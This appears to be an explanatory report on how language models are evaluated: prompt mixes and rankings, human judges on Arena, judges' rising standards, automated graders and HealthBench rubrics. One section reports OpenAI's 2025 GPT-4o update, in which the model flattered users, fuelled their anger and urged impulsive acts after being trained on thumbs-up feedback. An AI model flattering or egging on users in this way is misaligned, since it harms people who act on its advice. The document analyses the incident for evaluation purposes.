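The first and last mixes are equally diverse, but their scores differ by 26 points. No measure of diversity can show which mix is right, because that depends on whether the users want films or games. The even mix is the most diverse of the three, but its score would still be misleading for both a film website and a games studio.

These win rates are rough because each rests on an automated grader's verdicts on only 30 prompts, too few to distinguish 53.3% from 45% or 60%. Both models also date from 2023. The figures are useful for showing how the arithmetic works, but not for choosing a model today.

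GPT-4 wins under every mix in the table. When the two models are better at different kinds of prompts, as with Ada and Bix, the mix can also change which one is chosen. Suppose a model beats its baseline on 60% of coding prompts but only 45% of writing prompts. It looks better than the baseline if the prompts are 70% coding and 30% writing, where it wins 55.5% of comparisons, but worse if they are 20% coding and 80% writing, where it wins 48%.

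The win rate is 45% plus 15 points times the share of coding prompts, so it crosses 50% when that share is one third. To tell which model wins, an evaluator only needs to know whether the share is above or below a third.

### How much the mix changes real rankings

Tests that seem similar can cover subjects in quite different proportions. By BenchHub's labels, humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Arena's questions but more than half of MMLU's, although people use both to compare models' general ability. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science and technology, while the English version leans towards the humanities. A model that does worse on the Korean version may therefore be weaker at Korean or just weaker at science.

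*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tests how much this matters. The researchers drew sets of 1,000 questions from BenchHub in four ways: at random, evenly by subject, in Arena's subject proportions, and in those of MixEval, another general test. They drew 100 sets of each kind, which helps to separate the effect of the mix from chance, and evaluated 15 models with publicly available weights. A model's accuracy varied with the mix by 3.39 percentage points on average in English and 4.95 in Korean. The largest shift was 7.25 points. The overall order of the models stayed broadly similar, but in about half of the comparisons between two mixes, a model's typical rank changed by more than chance would explain.

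Differences between individual subjects were larger. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that ranked higher on science questions ranked lower on questions about art and sports. Models with almost the same overall score could also have different strengths. Among pairs with overall scores within five points, the median gap was 1.24 points overall but 4.70 points when the researchers compared the two models subject by subject.

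Most of these questions have stored answers. A program checked the multiple-choice and short answers, and a language model marked the longer ones against a reference answer or a rubric. The sets drawn in Arena's proportions matched its mix of subjects but did not reproduce its open-ended requests.

Ailem and colleagues changed the weight of individual questions on four tests. Three have fixed answers, and the fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, requires a summary, which is scored by word overlap with a reference. They first showed that models' results weren't independent from one question to the next, because on all four tests the results formed clearer clusters than they did after each model's results were shuffled across the questions. When they reweighted the questions according to those clusters, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking.

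For their best-known result, they drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the questions. The top two models swapped places on ANLI in about half of the sets, and scores on the three fixed-answer tests moved by up to 10%. Giving every question its own random weight in this way is equivalent to the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method of estimating sampling error, so the swaps mainly show that the top two models were practically tied on ANLI's 1,200 questions. They don't show that a realistic change of use would reverse the order. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the leader was clearly ahead, fewer than 0.01% of the weightings changed the result.

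Random weights are more informative when they apply to whole categories. Sha and Zhao applied them to the six tests in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models on automatically checked tasks. The top model changed in 38% of 10,000 weightings, and in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics test, so it would have been a poor choice for someone who wanted a model for mathematics.

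None of these studies measured how much the mix of prompts changes a ranking built from open-ended prompts and pairwise comparisons. Such a ranking also averages over prompts, so the mix must matter whenever models have different strengths, but it is less certain how often it changes the winner. In Arena, one model's win rate against another ranged from 53.3% to 96.7% across topics. This suggests that the mix could affect scores more than it did in BenchHub, but the range comes from a single pair of unequal models.

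### Comparing a prompt set with real requests

An evaluator who has a sample of real requests can measure how closely a prompt set resembles it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Kaur used two measures of similarity. TF-IDF compares the words that prompts share and gives rare words more weight, while comparing embeddings can also detect similar meanings expressed in different words.

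| | Word similarity (TF-IDF) | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Safety prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The safety prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Two measures that compare whole collections instead of pairs of prompts also distinguished the safety prompts from the real queries. By those measures, the two safety sets were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so using both sets still doesn't cover real use.

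The threefold difference is stronger evidence that the safety sets are narrow than that they cover the wrong topics. Real queries about recipes, homework and software probably have little in common with one another, so any set on a single theme would have a low similarity to real queries as a whole. It would help to split the real queries in half at random and measure how similar the halves are, which would show what score a perfectly representative set would get.

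Kaur also points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary use, which differs from attack traffic. A set of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what real attackers type, as its designers intend. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The comparison shows only that the two sets don't represent ordinary use.

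A good score on an unrepresentative prompt set can be very weak evidence that a model works well in use. Kaur argues mathematically that if a model fails only on a kind of request that is nearly absent from the test but common in use, it can pass the test perfectly and fail most of its users. For example, a model that gives bad advice only in Portuguese would get full marks on an English prompt set. That score is evidence about how the model serves Portuguese speakers only if there is a separate reason to think it treats the two languages alike.

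A small distance doesn't prove that the sets match well, because the measures miss any differences that the underlying embeddings don't capture. An evaluator should also compare the sets directly on language, length, difficulty and the number of earlier messages.

### Reporting by category and changing the weights

The simplest remedy is to report a score for each category alongside the total. Readers can work out what a model offers a newsroom or a software company from scores of 60% on coding and 45% on writing, but not from a total of 55.5% alone.

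The evaluator can then combine the category scores in the proportions of a stated use:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the average score in one category, and each w is that category's share of the intended use, with the shares adding up to 1. Weighting each prompt by its category's share of the intended use divided by its share of the prompt set gives the same result. Coding makes up 12.5% of MT-Bench and 4.6% of ChatGPT requests, so to match ChatGPT, each coding prompt would count as about 0.37 of a prompt. For a company where half of the requests involve coding, each would count as four prompts.

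*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which deals with models whose ability varies sharply between similar tasks, recommends this kind of reweighting for both MT-Bench and Arena. It suggests weighting Arena's users as well as its prompts, because the results reflect the people who visit the site. It warns that a small fixed set such as MT-Bench may miss a model's worst weaknesses, which reweighting can't fix.

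Reweighting only works for kinds of requests that the prompt set contains. MT-Bench has no category for practical advice, the largest category of ChatGPT requests, so the evaluator has to collect prompts of that kind. If a category has only a few prompts, giving it a large weight also magnifies the effect of chance on the overall score.

The prompts within a category need to be typical too. Chiang and colleagues tested four coding topics, and GPT-4's win rate ranged from 65.0% to 96.7%. A company whose programmers mostly write database queries would want the figure for that topic, 73.3%. If an evaluator used game-programming prompts instead, the coding result could be more than 20 points off, even if "coding" had the right total weight.

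Another problem with Arena is that its visitors judge the answers as well as write the prompts. Giving medical questions more weight brings the mix of prompts closer to a clinic's, but the votes still come from people who may not notice when an answer gives the wrong dose.

The evaluator should therefore publish, along with the score, the share of each category and language, where the prompts came from, how the evaluator labelled them, and the weights. The evaluator should also fix the weights before looking at the results. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* warns that people could build a custom set to get the ranking they want. A seller of the invented model that wins on coding and loses on writing could announce a win just by choosing a mix with 40% coding. If the category scores are published too, a buyer can recalculate the overall score with different weights.

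### No single mix suits everyone

Ailem and colleagues argue that no distribution of prompts is universally correct, because the right one depends on the application. This is a serious objection to any public ranking that claims to find the best model overall. Weighting subjects equally doesn't avoid the objection, because it amounts to claiming that people want roleplay as often as help with writing. Using Arena's natural mix doesn't avoid it either, because the weights then depend on what Arena's visitors happened to ask about.

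A single total is still useful for following progress, as *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* acknowledges, and few readers want to study 64 subject scores. But the quality of a custom mix depends on the judgement of whoever chooses it. BenchHub's example mix for a legal chatbot gives equal weight to questions about law, questions that require reasoning and questions that need a long answer. Under this mix, the top two models swapped places compared with an even mix of subjects. But the reasoning and long-answer questions aren't limited to law, so much of the score could come from questions that a legal chatbot would never receive.

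Frequency may also be the wrong basis for weighting prompts. The dangerous symptom a hospital cares about most might appear only once in a representative set of 1,000 prompts, so a model that handled it badly would lose only a tenth of a percentage point from its average score. The hospital would do better to test prompts about such symptoms separately and set a minimum standard for them than to rely on the average.

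A buyer choosing between two models often doesn't need to know the exact mix of requests. If one model is better in every category, it wins whatever the mix. If each is better at something, the buyer can sort a couple of hundred of their own past requests by category and compare the result with the break-even point, which was one third coding in the invented example. If 20 of 200 requests involve coding, the share is clearly below a third and the baseline is the better choice. If 60 do, the sample is too small to show whether the true share is above or below a third, but the choice matters little because at 30% coding the model would win 49.5% of comparisons.

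## Using human judges

An evaluator who has people judge the models' answers must decide whom to choose, what to ask them and whether they have to check facts. These decisions also matter when using automated graders, because evaluators usually test such graders against human verdicts.

The person who wrote the prompt knows best what they wanted but may miss factual errors, since people tend to ask about things they don't know. Paid crowd workers are easier to control, because the evaluator can recruit people of particular ages or from particular countries, give them instructions and drop those who don't try. However, they often make up their requests and won't have to act on the answers. Experts catch more errors, but they are slow and expensive, and their preferences may differ from the user's. If an employee wants help with a message about a manager who took credit for their analysis,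 an employment lawyer may prefer a careful paragraph that the employee would never send.

Asking judges which of two answers is better is quick, but it leaves each judge to decide how much accuracy matters compared with tone. Asking about each quality separately can show why an answer won, if judges can assess those qualities. Rating each answer, say from 1 to 5, can show that both are poor, which choosing between them can't. But judges use the scale differently, so one may give an answer a 3 and another a 4 even if they agree on how good it is.

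### Quick votes and fact-checked verdicts

Visitors to Arena can vote without looking anything up. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13b-chat or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to graduate students at Berkeley and asked them to check the answers against outside sources such as a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. The study calls these students "experts", but they were careful checkers rather than specialists in the prompts' subjects.

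The visitors' votes agreed with an expert's verdict in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, depending on the expert and on which weaker model was being compared. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases when the weaker model was Llama and 79.4% when it was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the experts to taste. In one comparison, a visitor had pasted in a multiple-choice question about the life cycle of plants. GPT-4 Turbo gave only the correct option, while Llama gave the same option and explained it at length. Someone checking their homework might prefer the first answer, and someone revising for an exam the second. The researchers also found that visitors disagreed with the experts five to ten percentage points more often than the experts disagreed with each other.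 They attribute most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, though, the second expert agreed with the visitors more often than with the other expert.

All these agreement percentages are inflated because the models were so unequal. If two judges each picked GPT-4 Turbo 85% of the time without reading the answers, they would agree on about 75% of comparisons (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The table compares the reported agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge favored GPT-4 Turbo. The chance figures are rough because they ignore ties.

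| Judges | Llama: reported | Llama: by chance | GPT-3.5: reported | GPT-3.5: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

On the Llama comparisons, the first expert agreed with the visitors no more often than expected by chance. The sample is too small to conclude that those votes were worthless, and the other three agreement rates between visitors and experts are about 5 to 12 points above chance. Whether 75% agreement is good depends on how evenly matched the models were, so an evaluator who reports agreement should also report how often each judge picked each model.

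The visitors' votes were more reliable in aggregate than individually. Their win rate for GPT-4 Turbo was 81.2% against Llama and 76.3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the experts' win rates ranged from 82.5% to 89.4%. Both groups preferred GPT-4 Turbo, but the visitors' win rates were 6 to 13 points lower. Careless voting would have this effect, because random votes favour each model equally often and pull the win rate towards 50%. With enough votes, the better model would still win more than half of them. More votes don't help if most voters make the same mistake, such as trusting whichever answer sounds more confident.

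Surge AI argues that Arena's voters do make that mistake. The company examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. The losing answer had pointed out the difference. In another case, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

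These examples show that false answers sometimes win, but the 52% is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew how the visitor had voted, or how it counted ties. Careful judges with different tastes would often disagree about evenly matched models, even if nobody made a mistake. Surge also sells human labelling, so it stands to gain if developers stop trusting free votes.

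Surge adds that Arena has no quality control, though Chiang and colleagues had made a start with a program that flags abnormal users by comparing each user's votes with earlier votes on the same models. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 abnormal ones, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. On its stricter setting, the program flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. Such a filter can remove some spam, but it won't catch a sincere visitor who believes the answer about the cake pan.

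An evaluator can fact-check a random sample of votes and report both the win rate and how often the preferred answer contained a serious error. Reporting that error rate would have settled most of the argument between Surge and Arena. Checking a sample of 160 takes between 8 and 13 hours. Checking every vote isn't practical, because at three minutes each, the 243,000 conversations Arena had collected by January 2024 would have taken one person about 12,000 hours.

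### What disagreement can tell an evaluator

Some people may want a bare answer while others want it explained. Developers would benefit from knowing this, but an average hides it, and two or three verdicts per answer are too few to reveal it. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a majority of three randomly chosen judges will still pick B about 35% of the time. With 25 judges, that falls to about 15%.

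Jiang and colleagues therefore had 25 people rate each answer from 1 to 5. They used 50 open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat with 15 answers to each, which produced 18,750 ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of answers per query and record whether their preference was strong or weak, which produced another 12,500 verdicts. They measured disagreement with entropy, which also underlies the effective number of topics. Entropy is zero if all 25 people give the same verdict and highest if every possible verdict is equally common.

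Verdicts on most pairs had fairly high entropy, and on some pairs they were spread almost evenly over all the options. Ratings of single answers varied similarly. An average of 3 can mean that every judge found an answer passable, or that half gave it 5 and half gave it 1. A developer might leave the answer alone in the first case and ask users which style they want in the second.

Part of this variation depends on who the judges are. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) compared 28 models using judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They recruited from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and called their method HUMAINE. Another version of the abstract gives 21,352 participants and 27 models, probably because the team kept adding to the data. All three authors work for Prolific,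 which recruits research participants commercially and supplied the ones in this study. The company benefits from the conclusion that the choice of participants matters.

Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three messages, the participant compared the models on four qualities and then chose an overall winner, and could declare a tie each time. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. An automated monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

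Petrova and colleagues converted the verdicts into scores with an extended version of the Bradley–Terry model. They then weighted the groups of judges to match census figures, much as prompts can be reweighted by category.

Judges' age affected the rankings more than their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth and tenth among those over 55. Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and each group supplied only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons. But chance should affect political and ethnic groups about as much, so age probably does have a larger effect. The models date from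 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but there is no obvious reason why older and younger people would now want the same things.

The share of ties depended heavily on the question:

| What participants compared | Share of ties |
|---|---|
| Overall winner | 10% |
| Communication style and presentation | 17–20%, depending on age |
| Task performance and reasoning | 32% (ages 18–34) to 39% (55 and over) |
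| Trust, ethics and safety | 65% |

Petrova and colleagues give two possible explanations for the last row. The models may have been equally trustworthy, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart because ordinary conversations seldom test a model's ethics. Someone who has spent ten minutes asking two models about football has little basis for choosing the safer one. To compare models on safety, the researchers recommend conversations designed to raise the issue, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

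Participants called the models equal at the task about a third of the time, but declined to name an overall winner only about a tenth of the time. So in at least a fifth of the comparisons, something other than task performance decided the overall verdict. Style is the most likely explanation, because people rarely had trouble telling the models apart on it. An evaluator who asks only for an overall winner gets a clear answer, but can't tell how much of it comes from style.

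Judges may also struggle to assess answers on someone else's behalf. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", the informal habit of trying a model on one's own tasks and seeing how it feels. Of the 51 mostly technical people surveyed, 82% had done it. To imitate this, the researchers rewrote standard coding problems to suit imaginary users, including a beginner who wants explanations and an advanced developer who wants short, technical answers. Six graduate students then read pairs of answers and picked the one that better suited the user described.

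Two students agreed on average 94.4% of the time on the original problems, but only 40.0% of the time on the personalized versions. That is not much above the one in three expected if they chose at random between A, B and a tie.

The drop is large, but only 8 of the 32 comparisons used personalized prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the result noisy and inconclusive. The 94.4% is probably too high, because they had left out comparisons on which their automated graders didn't sufficiently agree. The students' comments are more useful than the numbers. Some admitted to skimming the longer answers and relying on rules of thumb, and several found it hard to judge whether an answer met a requirement they didn't fully understand or share, such as a request for a particular kind of technical analysis. If a prompt contains someone's personal requirements, it is safer to ask that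 person to judge the answers.

### Standards that rise

Even the same person judging the same models may give a different verdict a year later, as the rise in "both are bad" votes on Arena showed. Chen and colleagues, who found this rise, needed models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. They used dated versions that the developers promise not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with published weights. They left out names like gemini-pro, because the model behind such a name can change from one month to the next. This gave them 106 models and 2,231 pairs.

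They describe a voter as having a threshold r, the lowest quality that the voter will accept. If q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two answers as the voter sees them, the voter clicks "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

With the models fixed, such votes can become more common because voters raise their threshold, because they notice more flaws, or because something else makes the answers worse, such as harder prompts. To measure the trend, Chen and colleagues fitted

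share of "both are bad" votes = α_pair + β × months

Each pair of models has its own starting level, α_pair, so β reflects only how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share was 17.1%. In 2024 alone, the share rose by 1.91 points a month.

Harder prompts explain little of the rise. The trend was still 1.57 points after the researchers allowed for each prompt's language, length, difficulty and other recorded features. The companies don't seem to have secretly made their models worse, since the share also rose for pairs of models with published weights and for those whose answers stayed the same length. Changes to Arena's website don't account for the rise either, since the share rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month in the periods between changes. The data don't include the text of the prompts,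 so a subtle change in what people asked could have contributed, but it would have had to affect the votes far more than all the recorded features together.

Voters had also become harder to please. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 2.30 points a month. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month, so regular visitors growing tired of Arena can't fully explain the change. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next. Better chatbots, on Arena or elsewhere, probably raised people's expectations gradually, although Chen and colleagues didn't record which chatbots the voters had used.

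The stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner, by contrast, was flat in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). It had fallen during 2023, at one time to 9.4 points below its May level, but Arena had few votes and few models then. So there is good evidence that relative verdicts are stable from December 2023 onwards, but only weak evidence before that.

Judges' rising standards can completely hide chatbots' progress if it is measured only by how often judges call both answers bad. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

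An evaluator can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the comparison. Any change in the verdicts on those models has to come from the judges or the prompts, so the evaluator can subtract it from the results for other models. Suppose people reject a company's chatbot 15% of the time in January and 21% in June. If the rejection rate for the unchanged models rose by 5.5 points over the same months, subtracting that from the chatbot's 6-point increase leaves only half a point that may reflect a decline in the chatbot.

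Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from the verdicts on its own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average was 0.19, and only three models still showed a significant rise in rejections. The method depends on judges becoming stricter with all models at about the same rate, which seems to have been roughly true on Arena.

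Even old models keep receiving new prompts. An evaluator who wants a stricter reference can save prompts with their answers and ask new judges about them each month, so that the task stays the same as well as the model. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking judges which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable, so that a change in standards isn't mistaken for a change in ranking. They advise against removing the drift from every report. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a company should know that its old model no longer satisfies them, even though it hasn't got worse.

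### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Even careful, representative judges with steady standards report only what they think of an answer when they read it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

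According to OpenAI's account, quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, the ChatGPT update did well in offline evaluations, which the company runs without live users, and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of everyone else. A few expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, because its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch the sycophancy and its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

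The testers might have been more definite if OpenAI had asked them about sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of the episode, OpenAI told them to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. An expert judging style may well notice that something is wrong without being able to name it.

User feedback had also helped shape the update. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI explains that it made several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT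 develops over time.

The users who liked the new version could have been careful and typical. Suppose the employee, still furious late at night, asks ChatGPT whether to send the manager an angry email. One model tells them that they are completely right and should send it. Another suggests waiting until morning and asks what they hope will happen. The employee could easily and sincerely prefer the first answer, then regret the email the next day.

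None of the remedies for poor human judgements would detect that judges are favouring flattery. Collecting more votes would measure the same preference more precisely, and recruiting judges to match the census would show that it was widespread. Fact-checkers might find nothing false in either answer. The flattering model could also win every pairwise comparison, even though that method works well when standards rise.

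An evaluator can measure benefit more directly by asking about it. Judges who aren't personally involved can assess whether an answer encourages a bad decision, though their instructions would need to include that question, which those for OpenAI's testers did not. Better still, the evaluator can go back to the employee after a week or two and ask whether they sent the email, what happened and which answer they now wish they had followed. Follow-ups are slow, many people won't reply, and a good answer can still lead to a bad meeting. A company still has good reason to do them if its chatbot is for people in distress or anyone else who may act on what it tells them.

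## Setting up an automated grader

People are too slow to judge every answer each time a developer changes a model, so evaluators often use an automated grader. To set one up, the evaluator picks a language model, writes its instructions and decides what form its verdicts take, and each of these choices can bias the score.

### Four formats

In a pairwise comparison, the grader might see two replies to an employee whose manager took credit for their analysis, with the instruction "Decide which answer would help this employee more. Reply A, B or tie." As Zheng and colleagues point out, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. The evaluator can avoid this growth by comparing every model with one baseline. The verdict can also depend on which answer comes first.

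Scoring answers individually takes one call to the grader per answer, with a prompt such as "Rate from 1 to 10 how well this answer would help the employee." Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the evaluator switches to a different grader.

The grader may also rate how an answer sounds without checking it against the request. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested this in *MM-JudgeBias* with 26 graders that can read both text and images. The graders scored answers out of ten, then scored them again after the researchers removed or replaced the question, the image or both. When the question was replaced with an unrelated one, nearly every grader cut its scores almost to the minimum. When the question and image were both blank, Gemini 3 Pro's scores lost 99% of the points they could lose, but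 GPT-5.1's lost only 20%, equivalent to a drop from 9 to 7.4. An evaluator can do the same check on a text grader by blanking out the requests and seeing whether the scores fall sharply.

Grading against a reference gives the grader a good answer to compare with the candidate's, along with an instruction such as "Here is an adviser's answer. The candidate may take a different approach, but mark it down if it contradicts the adviser on employment law." Someone has to write a reference for every prompt, and a good answer may still lose marks for differing from the reference, as with word overlap. The format works best when part of the answer can be right or wrong.

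A rubric written for each prompt breaks the judgement into small questions, such as "Does the draft say which analysis the employee did? Reply yes or no." Each question is worth some points, so the result shows why an answer scored well, but someone has to think of all the questions in advance.

The table shows what each format would cost for ten models and 500 prompts.

| Format | Grader calls | What someone writes for the prompts |
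|---|---|---|
| Every pair of models, in both orders | 45,000 | Nothing |
| Each model against an outside baseline, in both orders | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Single score | 5,000 | Nothing |
| Reference answer | 5,000 | 500 answers |
| Rubric with 11 criteria, one call each | 55,000 | 5,500 criteria |

The calls are cheap, and for most rubrics the main expense is the experts' time. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paid about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, with both orders included. At those prices, the 45,000 calls in the first row would cost about $23 or $340. A grader can also check a whole rubric in one call, though the prompt gets longer. *RubriX* (2026) notes that when a rubric describes what each score level means, the grader has to process all the descriptions again for every answer.

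### HealthBench, a rubric for every conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how models respond in 5,000 conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a larger collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that most of the conversations are synthetic and that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a similar Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

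Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion without seeing the points. A program then calculates

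score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose someone with a cold asks about taking leftover antibiotics, and the rubric has three positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 8 for recommending the tablets. An answer that meets the criteria worth 7 and 3 scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also says the tablets "can't hurt", it incurs the penalty and scores 2/15, or 13%. The maximum includes only the positive criteria, and an answer that meets none of them can score below zero if it incurs a penalty.

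To check the grader, OpenAI compared its judgements with physicians'. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always output "met" would look fairly accurate. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which averages separate scores for how well the grader identifies "met" and "not met" cases. Always outputting "met" would score about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another.

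The physicians in this check judged only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations and cover matters such as emergency referrals. Most of the 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation, and a grader can treat the two kinds differently. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared the grades that another grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published for it. Gemma's grades were 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 higher on a subset of hard conversations, but 6.4 lower on the consensus criteria. No single correction can make the two graders' scores comparable, so an evaluator should compare models only under the same grader.

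The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so better prompts won't remove most disagreement. Still, adding the patient's age or the dose they took is one of the few fixes an evaluator can make before grading starts.

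### What can go wrong with a rubric

Experts can write criteria that are medically correct but still score answers badly. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, examined HealthBench Professional, a later test with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. Many of the criteria combine several requirements. Suppose a criterion awards 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but would get only 2 if each sign were a separate criterion worth 2 points. Criteria that require "all of" a list have the opposite effect, because an answer that mentions two of three signs gets nothing.

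Dixit and Hosseini split the bundles and had the same grader mark the same answers again. In the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" bundles lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all of" bundles raised them by about 19. The two changes partly cancelled out. When they split every bundle, the overall scores of six models fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points and their ranking stayed the same. Bundling is therefore a bigger problem for someone who needs a model to reach a fixed score than for someone choosing between models.

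They recommend splitting bundled requirements into separate criteria, but acknowledge that the criterion's author may have meant "at least one". If any of three painkillers would be suitable, naming one is enough, and splitting the criterion would reward a model for listing all three.

A rubric can also leave out something important. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of five language models flagged the rubric as missing a criterion the prompt called for. That figure is uncertain because the models often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, and no physicians checked their judgments. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes the original HealthBench for not explaining its weights or formally linking its criteria to medical evidence. A reader can't tell, for example, why one statement is worth 7 points rather than 4.

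Some rubrics don't determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) finds that earlier work has ignored this problem. Suppose a rubric asks for an email that is firm and tactful but doesn't weight the two qualities, and one draft is firm while the other is tactful. The grader will still name a winner if asked, but the choice will reflect its own weighting rather than the evaluator's. Vague criteria have a similar effect. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older education research in which vague criteria led human raters to fall back on their overall impression.

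In HealthBench's scoring, points for minor criteria can make up for missing an essential one. *ClinConsensus* tries to prevent this with a threshold. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit until it meets ten. An answer that meets 15 would score 50% on a plain average but gets 6/21, or 29%, with the threshold. Because the criteria are weighted equally, an answer can still pass the threshold without the one warning the patient needed.

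The researchers chose ten because physicians who answered 285 of the cases themselves met 10.2 criteria on average. The eleven models tested met about 12 to 16, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because other physicians graded the physicians' answers and GPT-5.1 graded the models'. A busy doctor probably leaves out what seems obvious, while a chat model tends to list everything. A long rubric of things to include rewards listing everything, so rubrics don't remove the advantage of long answers.

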